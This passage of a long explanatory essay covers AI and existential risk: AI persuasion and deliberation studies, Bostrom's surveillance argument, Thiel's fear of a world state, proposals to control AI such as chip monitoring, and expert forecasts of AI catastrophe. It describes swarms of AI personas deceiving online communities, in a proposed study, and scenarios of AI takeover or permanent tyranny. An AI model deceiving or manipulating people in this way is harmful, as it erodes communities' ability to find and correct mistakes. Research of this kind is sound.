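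### How AI could help people correct mistakes

AI's ability to supply many facts quickly can also help people who want to find out the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The AI could respond to the particular evidence each person gave, which a general leaflet cannot do.

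This help works less well if people think the AI has a political agenda. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Such suspicion could protect people from propaganda, but it could also stop them from listening to accurate chatbots.

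AI may also help people deliberate. In another study published in *Science* in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. The mediator used a small group's opinions on a political question to draft a statement that the group might support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But a group can agree and still be wrong, and a mediator that always steered people towards a bland compromise might hide a disagreement they needed to discuss.

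*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with many further proposals. One chapter describes an assistant that would check facts, summarise comments and point out contradictions during a public debate. Another suggests that AI could put official language into plain words and help people turn their experience into an argument that officials will recognise. In the contaminated town, a tool like this might have collected the families' separate complaints and shown them that the complaints had a common cause. However, it would need a way to check which families were real, or a swarm could fill it with false reports.

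### How researchers could test the loss of self-correction

Most of the persuasion experiments measured whether individuals changed their minds. Testing self-correction would require studying whole groups over time and measuring whether they discovered and reversed a mistake.

For example, researchers could recruit online communities of 50 people and let each one manage a real budget for three months. One supplier would overcharge, and each member would receive only a small part of the evidence, so members would have to compare what they knew to discover the problem. The researchers would randomly assign each community to face a swarm of AI personas defending the supplier, a few paid human trolls, no interference, or the same swarm but with an AI assistant to help members deliberate.

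The experiment would mainly measure what share of communities dismissed the supplier and how long they took. If 80 per cent of ordinary communities did so, compared with 60 per cent of those with a swarm, researchers would need about 80 communities in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 50 people per community, each group would have 4,000 people. The experiment would need fewer people in total than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited in 2025, but it would be much longer and more expensive.

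The researchers should then remove the personas and introduce a different mistake. If the communities corrected it normally, the swarm's damage would have been temporary. If members still distrusted one another and missed the mistake, that would be the first good evidence that a swarm's harm can continue after the swarm is gone.

The experiment would be less realistic because, after what happened on Reddit, researchers would have an ethical duty to warn people that some members might be artificial. The warning could make them unusually suspicious. To measure how much harm suspicion does by itself, researchers could give a control group the same warning but no swarm. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest simulating swarms with AI agents in artificial social networks. This would be cheaper and could expose weaknesses in detection software, but the agents standing in for the public might not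 respond as people would.

Researchers could get better evidence from real platforms if companies shared their data. When a company deletes a network of fake accounts, researchers could compare the communities the accounts had entered with similar ones they had not, and see how quickly each corrected the next false rumour. Schroeder and colleagues propose an observatory in which universities and other organisations would collect evidence of AI influence campaigns, and it could gather such cases from many countries. The fear of a lasting loss of self-correction would look much more reasonable if communities stayed worse at correcting rumours for years after the fake accounts had gone, while recovery within weeks would count against it.

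## Does protection against extinction require mass surveillance?

A dictator might install cameras everywhere to stay in power, and an elected government might do the same to stop a terrorist from releasing a deadly virus. Someone who puts survival first could see the elected government's cameras as a safeguard, while someone who fears lasting rule by a few would worry that a future dictator could use them. People can disagree for similar reasons about whether to halt technology. A world that stopped inventing things would face no new weapons, but it would be permanently stagnant, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

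Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most detailed case that survival might require watching everyone, but it leaves open whether doing so would be a good idea overall.

### Why ordinary policing might not be enough

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than caution.

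Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the version of events he calls optimistic, governments might have closed physics departments, but somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might then have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning banned materials.

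Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

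Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened human survival. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not adopt it. He leaves open whether his own version is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

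Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives, which leaves very effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. He compares such a country, even one that refused out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

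The policing would have to be extremely effective. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent, 80 cities would still be destroyed. If a single success could kill everyone, then to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

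### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a system of this kind and calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. Software interprets the video and sound in real time and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them, and both software and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use such a system.

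He points out that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of its economic output. The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate. In 2019 the total would have been a little over $1 trillion, which was below 1 per cent of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, but slightly above it at market exchange rates. Either way, a rich country could probably afford to watch its own people.

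Bostrom warns that the same system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If followers of a harmful ideology took control of it, they might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

Bostrom takes these dangers seriously but also worries about waiting to build a surveillance system. The world might have only days or hours between the discovery of an easily made weapon and its first use, while a reliable system would take years to build. Governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of it. He suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before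 it reveals anything. He also argues that building one carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

The safeguard works only while those bodies remain independent, and a leader who controlled the courts and the legislature might soon control those bodies too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight frequently fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes.

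Bostrom says his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of these arguments. He suggests starting with much more modest steps, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials. Companies could also make DNA to order under close supervision, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. He thinks such measures would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

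### Objections to watching everyone

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

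This greatly affects how much surveillance the argument would justify. Of the 8,000 people in the earlier example, perhaps only one in a thousand would have the skill and patience to carry out an attack. The police would then face eight plotters and could miss no more than one in 800. Investigators might approach that target by watching laboratories and suppliers. However, AI could increase the number of capable plotters by giving unskilled people expert help. It would therefore help to know more about who these people are and what stops them now, which Bostrom's paper does not examine in detail.

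A system that watched everyone would also accuse many innocent people. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, it would flag 80,000 people worldwide. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

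Watching citizens also does little to reduce the dangers from governments and large companies. Bostrom accepts that better domestic surveillance could even make wars between states worse, because efficient states can raise bigger armies. He counts a race to build superintelligence among the dangers from powerful actors, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. As long as only a few organisations can build such a system, preventing the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear requires controlling those organisations, but not mass surveillance.

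### Thiel's fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook, fears that the search for safety could itself produce the catastrophe. He made the argument in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and recordings leaked the following month. He puts it in terms of the Antichrist, the tyrant who, according to some Christians, will rule the world before its end.

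In Thiel's account, this ruler would look like a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and ethics and appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping authority (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*). Climate activists and AI safety researchers would unknowingly help by creating worldwide treaties, uniform regulations and moratoriums on AI, which the ruler could later use to govern. Thiel fears that a world government could suppress dissent and freeze innovation (Fortune, 2026). He named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of people who want to "stop all science", although Yudkowsky campaigns against superintelligent AI, not science in general.

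Thiel had explained the reasoning more clearly a year earlier, in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. He said that older stories never properly explained how the Antichrist took over the world, and relied on hypnotic speeches that nobody could remember. He argued that there has been a better explanation since 1945, because people frightened of apocalyptic weapons might accept a ruler who promised to protect them.

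According to The Singju Post's transcript, *Apocalypse Now*, the interviewer also read Thiel a version of a sentence from Bostrom's paper. Thiel answered that the secular choice of "one world or none" and the religious choice of "Antichrist or Armageddon" are somehow the same. But the quotation made Bostrom sound more committed to global governance than he is. He was describing what would reliably solve certain problems between states, and his paper leaves open whether that solution would be worth it.

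Thiel also thinks too much caution is dangerous. *EA as Antichrist*, an EA Forum reconstruction of his argument, explains that he expects a stagnant economy to lead to conflict because people will fight over a fixed supply of resources. He sees AI as the only likely source of technological growth in the near future, so he would accept more risk from it. This is the easiest part of his case to doubt, because if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses will need decades to make full use of existing AI, a pause in building more powerful systems might slow growth fairly little at first.

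Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel's theology may be sincere but finds it suspiciously convenient, since it condemns the institutions that could regulate Thiel's companies. He also objects that people can't debate a regulation honestly when its supporters are accused of serving the Antichrist. These are fair criticisms of how Thiel argues, but Thiel's political claim doesn't depend on his theology or motives. Cremer and Kemp, whose politics are very different from his, also fear that the threat of extinction could become an excuse for emergency powers.

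The historical evidence for Thiel's argument is mixed. People have feared nuclear war for eighty years without forming a world government. Bostrom uses the same history to support the opposite worry, that fear is too weak to make states cooperate. Countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, but their treaty did not give anyone the power to rule.

Fear has changed national governments much faster. Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The government used that law to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015. Fear might therefore be more likely to produce many national surveillance states than one world government.

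### What proposals to control AI would watch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that racing through an intelligence explosion is likely to go very wrong. But it lists how to avoid authoritarianism as an unanswered question, and asks how little intervention in other countries (AI surveillance, for example) would keep the world stable. Proposals to control AI vary widely in how much surveillance of ordinary people they would involve.

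| Proposal | What someone would watch | Who would watch | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon | Every citizen | National police, perhaps under a global authority | Whoever controls the police |
| Monitoring computing power | Advanced chips and large data centres | Governments or international inspectors | Governments that withdraw |
| A single international project | Its own staff, and anyone who might build a rival | The project and its member governments | The members, while they can still overrule it |
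| A coordinated slowdown | AI companies and their training of new models | Auditors, governments and rival companies | Any major participant that resumes |

Monitoring computing power is possible because the most powerful AI systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, called for a way to verify the location of exported chips. One method is to send a chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. The delay shows roughly where the chip is, but not what anyone is using it for.

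Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This would affect many universities and small companies, but hardly any households. They would also restrict scientists' speech by banning the publication of research into more efficient AI methods.

One argument for strict rules is that chip monitoring may become less effective over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that building a dangerous system now takes 100,000 chips, and that better methods cut the number to a third each year. After about nine years, eight chips would be enough. Eventually somebody might do it with a few home computers, and inspectors who wanted to prevent that would have to extend their monitoring from data centres to private citizens.

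Inspectors could also learn about citizens from data centres, because the same chips run the chatbots that people confide in. Counting the chips' calculations would reveal little about anyone, but reading the data being processed would give inspectors access to millions of private conversations.

Under a single international project, countries would build advanced AI together and stop anyone else from building it. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested that an AGI project could learn from Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, in which the United States at first held most of the votes.

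Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* doubts that any existing institution could house such a project without provoking an attack. Other countries would fear whoever was in charge if they thought the project could control its AI, and would fear the AI itself if they thought it could not. The project would also have to keep stopping its rivals, which could require spying on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that, if an American national project succeeded, people could let future superintelligent systems decide how much to intervene in other countries. The AI, or whoever controlled it, would then have great influence over how closely everyone else was watched.

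A coordinated slowdown would need the least surveillance but would also be the easiest to abandon. Keep The Future Human argues that no company or country feels able to stop alone while its rivals continue, so each would want proof that the others had slowed down. Auditors could look for that proof in companies' training records and electricity use. Monitoring for the slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 would therefore focus mainly on AI companies.

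The terms for ending a protective measure matter as much as who carries out the surveillance. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. The statement didn't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met. A ban that countries can easily leave may also fail to protect people for long. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

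Making a ban harder to leave would mean giving somebody the power to enforce it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers organisations that could order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems, and warns that one able to monitor public safety worldwide could do great harm if people misused it. Requiring several countries to approve each shutdown, and letting the organisation's powers expire unless legislatures renewed them, would reduce that danger but might slow the organisation down in an emergency.

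### When a safeguard is worth the risk of tyranny

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction this century from 5 to 3 per cent but raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 1 to 4 per cent. Someone who counts only extinction will think the measure reduces the danger, while someone who thinks lasting tyranny is just as bad will see the combined risk rise from 6 to 7 per cent.

For views in between, let extinction count as a loss of 1 and lasting tyranny as a loss of k:

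expected loss without the measure = 0.05 + 0.01k

expected loss with the measure = 0.03 + 0.04k

The measure is worthwhile only if 0.02 is greater than 0.03k, so tyranny must be less than two-thirds as bad as extinction. In other words, the regime would have to preserve more than a third of the future's value.

These risks are invented, and fairly small changes to them can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Fall in extinction risk (points) | Rise in tyranny risk (points) | The measure pays if k is below |
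|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| The measure prevents half as many extinctions | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| It adds twice as much risk of tyranny | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| It adds a third as much risk of tyranny | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It expires unless renewed, which makes it safer but less effective | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If extinction risk could fall by 0.5 to 4 points and tyranny risk could rise by 0.5 to 6, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 8. Almost any opinion about tyranny would then be compatible with either decision.

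k is also uncertain, because it depends on how long the regime lasts as well as how bad it is. Suppose a tyranny would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value if it were permanent, and almost none if it eventually fell. With a 70 per cent chance of permanence, k would be 0.63 and the original measure would just be worth taking, but with an 80 per cent chance, k would be 0.72 and the measure would not be worth taking.

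Using the average of each uncertain number can also give the wrong answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the measure stays under democratic control or falls into the hands of people who want to abuse it. In the good case it adds 1 point to the risk of tyranny, and k is 0.3. In the bad case it adds 5 points, and k is 0.9. Multiplying the averages, 3 points and 0.6, gives a harm of 1.8 points, so the measure seems worthwhile because it saves 2. But the expected harm is the average of 1 × 0.3 and 5 × 0.9, which is 2.4 points, more than the measure saves. This kind of error could be common, because the people most likely to turn a safeguard into a tyranny may also be those who would run the worst tyrannies.

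Some safeguards avoid this trade-off. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could reduce the risks of both extinction and tyranny. A treaty that prevented anyone from building AGI might also reduce both, since it would deny a would-be dictator the AI soldiers and officials that could make his rule permanent. If it cut the risk of extinction from 5 to 3 per cent and the risk of tyranny from 1 to 0.5 per cent, it would be worth having however bad tyranny was. But the treaty would have to apply to governments as well as companies. If the governments enforcing it kept their own AGI projects, it would remove their competitors and make lasting tyranny more likely.

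## What can be known about humanity's long-run future?

To weigh a safeguard against the tyranny it might bring, people need to know how likely each danger is. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because, among millions of houses over decades, a fairly steady share has burned each year. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure this way and "uncertainty" for those they cannot.

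In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, say that deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how probable the outcomes are, or how good each outcome would be. An insurer who covers a new kind of battery may not know how likely a fire is, but still knows how fires spread and that they are bad. Someone who asks whether AI will lead to permanent tyranny faces all three kinds of uncertainty.

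### Why the social threats are so hard to put odds on

Nobody has ever lived under a world government or in a state that could do without its people's labour. The records of how often dictatorships fall come from countries where soldiers could refuse to shoot, so they don't cover regimes that could do without human soldiers.

The threats also interact. Suppose severe surveillance, mass manipulation and the loss of democratic control each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century. The chance of all three is 0.1 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if any one of them always leads to the other two. So even if we knew the exact probability of each threat, our estimate for all three together could vary a hundredfold, and nobody has measured how strongly one threat leads to another.

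People react to forecasts, and their reaction can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a government will act only if experts put the risk of a catastrophe above 10 per cent. The true risk is 2 per cent if it acts and 20 per cent if it does nothing. The experts cannot publish a correct number. Any forecast above 10 per cent makes the government act, which lowers the risk to 2 per cent, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 20 per cent.

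Two people could agree on every fact about life in the year 3000 and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. For example, people then might be healthy, well entertained and fond of the AI council that governs them, but have no way to dismiss it.

People can still estimate the probability of an event that happens only once, as they do when they bet on an election, and some forecasters have good records. But forecasters can only assign probabilities to outcomes they have thought of. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) tried to list everything that might lead towards an existential catastrophe, then ranked sources missing from the list among the most likely. One member found this worrying because "Bayesianism breaks down when your categories are imperfect".

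### What experts have estimated

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years, the largest single part of his total of one in six. He made clear that this was his own judgement.

Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, held a tournament on the subject. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers encouraged participants to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts, but the two groups still disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster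 gave about 2 per cent. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the figures were 3 per cent and about 0.4 per cent.

Results so far do not show which group to believe. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-range questions from the tournament and found that the two groups had done equally well and that both had underestimated AI progress. Skill at predicting the next three years would also be weak evidence of skill at predicting 2100.

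An EA Forum post describes a smaller study in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. According to the institute's full report, the answer to the best question would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Much of their dispute was apparently about how soon things might go wrong, since they came much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

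The institute's more recent figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median AI expert gave a 5 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the world's people, and the median superforecaster gave 2.4 per cent, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The gap is much smaller than in 2022, but the institute had recruited a different panel of experts, so the change does not necessarily mean that the two sides are converging.

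Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on how fast AI improves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one happened, so predictions about AI depend partly on predictions about politics.

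AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger group. It announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The project wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent answered. On average, they gave an 18.3 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

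AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024. This survey and the 2026 LEAP survey both came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the report released on 5 November by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report mainly concludes that AI development at Anthropic is already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI is helping. Some prominent researchers became much more alarmed, but few people can check whether this alarm is justified because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

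Small changes of wording can also change the answers a great deal. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing. In the previous year's survey, the share who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the framing of that survey's questions promoted the idea of an existential threat.

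Even the people who write forecasting questions can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the LEAP panel, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked people to predict what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and had treated the answers as probabilities. But someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will say "rapid" may still think rapid progress is very unlikely.

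Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 per cent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei for a "catastrophic outcome". Hinton, who has given 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

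Estimates of existential risk from AI are often around 10 per cent, but this repetition is weak evidence that the figure is correct. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers clustered around 10 per cent, although human answers vary widely. The models' agreement adds little evidence because they learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include reports of these same surveys.

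Better surveys might reduce the disagreement between experts, but each expert would still be unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

### Which estimates count people who survive without power

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a stated time span and assumptions. Knowing which outcomes a question includes is just as important. The group figures below are medians.

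| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Counts survivors without power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% | Yes |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% | No |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% | No |
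| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | None | 10% | Yes |
| LEAP, May and June 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity or more | 2100 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% | No |

The questions about deaths cover disasters that humanity could recover from, but not a permanent loss of power in which nobody is killed. The 5 per cent in the last row and the 10 per cent above it refer to different events.

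None of these questions is specifically about lasting tyranny. Ord's one in ten covers AI with the wrong goals, so a dictatorship run with perfectly obedient AI would count under a different risk in Ord's total. The AI Impacts question is ambiguous about such a regime. If a few hundred people used obedient machines to rule the world forever, nearly everyone would be powerless, but a respondent might reasonably say that the human species was still in charge.

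The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts, how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave roughly a 25 per cent chance of at least four if AI progress is rapid. The survey question did not cover whether those governments would stay in power after 2040.

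*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They put the chance that the centralisation of power would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at more than 10 per cent, even with practical safeguards. But the study's examples of catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a peaceful, profitable tyranny might cause neither. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 23.5 per cent of the experts named the centralisation of power among their three greatest concerns, which placed it second to weapons and cyberattacks.

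AI Impacts also asked researchers about their level of concern. Portfolio reports that around 70 per cent thought authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, in which 28.2 per cent saw the greatest danger in structural effects such as the concentration of power and weaker institutions. These answers show what researchers worry about, not how likely it is, and people can worry most about whatever seems closest.

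Caplan's personal estimate of the chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years is still one of the few anyone has offered. A survey could ask how likely it is that fewer than a thousand people will hold decisive control over the world by 2100, and then how likely that control would be to last another thousand years. Researchers could eventually check the first answer against what happened, but nobody alive today is likely to live long enough to check the second.

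### Whether present actions can matter for so long

Even if humanity is likely to survive this century, people might be unable to improve the distant future. The effects of their actions may fade, as most laws and empires have, or may last but in ways nobody can foresee.

Greaves examined the second objection in a 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*. A driver who stops for a pedestrian may slightly change when several people get home, and therefore which children they conceive, with consequences that continue forever. Greaves thinks such cases are not very troubling, because stopping is no more likely than driving on to produce a future tyrant, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. She finds cases much harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Monitoring AI chips might prevent a takeover, but it might also give a later dictator control of the world's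 computers. There are plausible reasons to expect either outcome, so the effects do not simply cancel out.

The first objection depends on how often changes are undone. A political system with a 10 per cent chance of being undone in any century will last an average of 1,000 years, by the arithmetic Thorstad applied to humanity's survival. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, it will last an average of a million years.

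Someone who thinks the lower rate is unlikely may still have to take it seriously. With a 99 per cent chance of the higher rate and a 1 per cent chance of the lower one, the expected duration is about 11,000 years, and over nine-tenths of that comes from the lower rate. Taking this reasoning further leads back to Pascal's mugging, since a one-in-a-million chance of a system that lasts a trillion years adds a million years to the expected duration.

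In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill replies to the objection that the effects of events fade over time. He looks for events that could easily go another way, whose effects would last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and which would change how valuable we should expect the future to be. History has changed constantly so far, but it could still settle, as a roulette ball does. He thinks several causes of that change could soon end.

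Some of MacAskill's mechanisms would give people more control over what comes after them. As in *AGI and Lock-in*, AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and leaders might no longer lose power by dying. He adds that two rival powers could bind themselves by treaty in the same way, so such control would not require a single world ruler. People may also become able to alter their own beliefs, and a zealot could then choose a faith that no evidence would change.

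Rulers could also design the next generation, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AI. He suggests that such a dictatorship would not need to watch its citizens, because it would know that they would never rebel. If he is right, surveillance could fall because control was complete, so the amount of surveillance would be a poor measure of the danger.

Other mechanisms would remove sources of disruption. MacAskill and *AGI and Lock-in* both discuss the end of invention and of foreign rivals, and MacAskill also expects better predictions to spare leaders many of their mistakes. If star systems proved easy to defend, whoever settled them first could keep them, so an early auction or a first-come, first-served rule might decide who owned most of the universe.

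A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, asks what would happen if several immortal institutions with different values fought one another. Natural selection might then continue over a longer timescale, without a fixed outcome. If defence were easy, no group could eliminate another, which would partly answer the question, but a peaceful group that grew faster might still come to outweigh the rest.

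A government could develop some of the mechanisms for locking in its power after it had begun to rule. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that can secure its power for ten years uses them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. After twenty such steps it would have ruled for more than ten million years. Its chance of lasting that long would be only about 12 per cent if each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about 82 per cent if each had a 99 per cent chance. It would therefore need rulers who are extremely reliable at securing power from early on, or who improve quickly with practice.

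MacAskill also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. These figures imply only about a 25 per cent chance that the region would stay empty. Judging how much extinction matters for the very long run therefore requires judging whether humans would do better than their replacements, and sceptics about the distant future say nobody can make that kind of judgement. His figures are guesses, and his argument will not persuade anyone who cares about human beings in particular.

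He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, if the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and events this century change the chance of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 per cent, the variance falls by about a third in both cases. That is a large change for one century, but it leaves too much undecided for the future to be called "set in stone". He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

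The third is MacAskill's own judgement, not a calculation. It depends partly on an intelligence explosion, which he thinks has a more than one in three chance of starting within ten years. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns how much this century will settle, not how much anyone can steer the outcome. His mechanisms are a good answer to the claim that all effects fade, but a weaker answer to Greaves, because someone can believe that an AI treaty will shape the next million years and still not know whether to sign it.

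### How to choose without agreed odds

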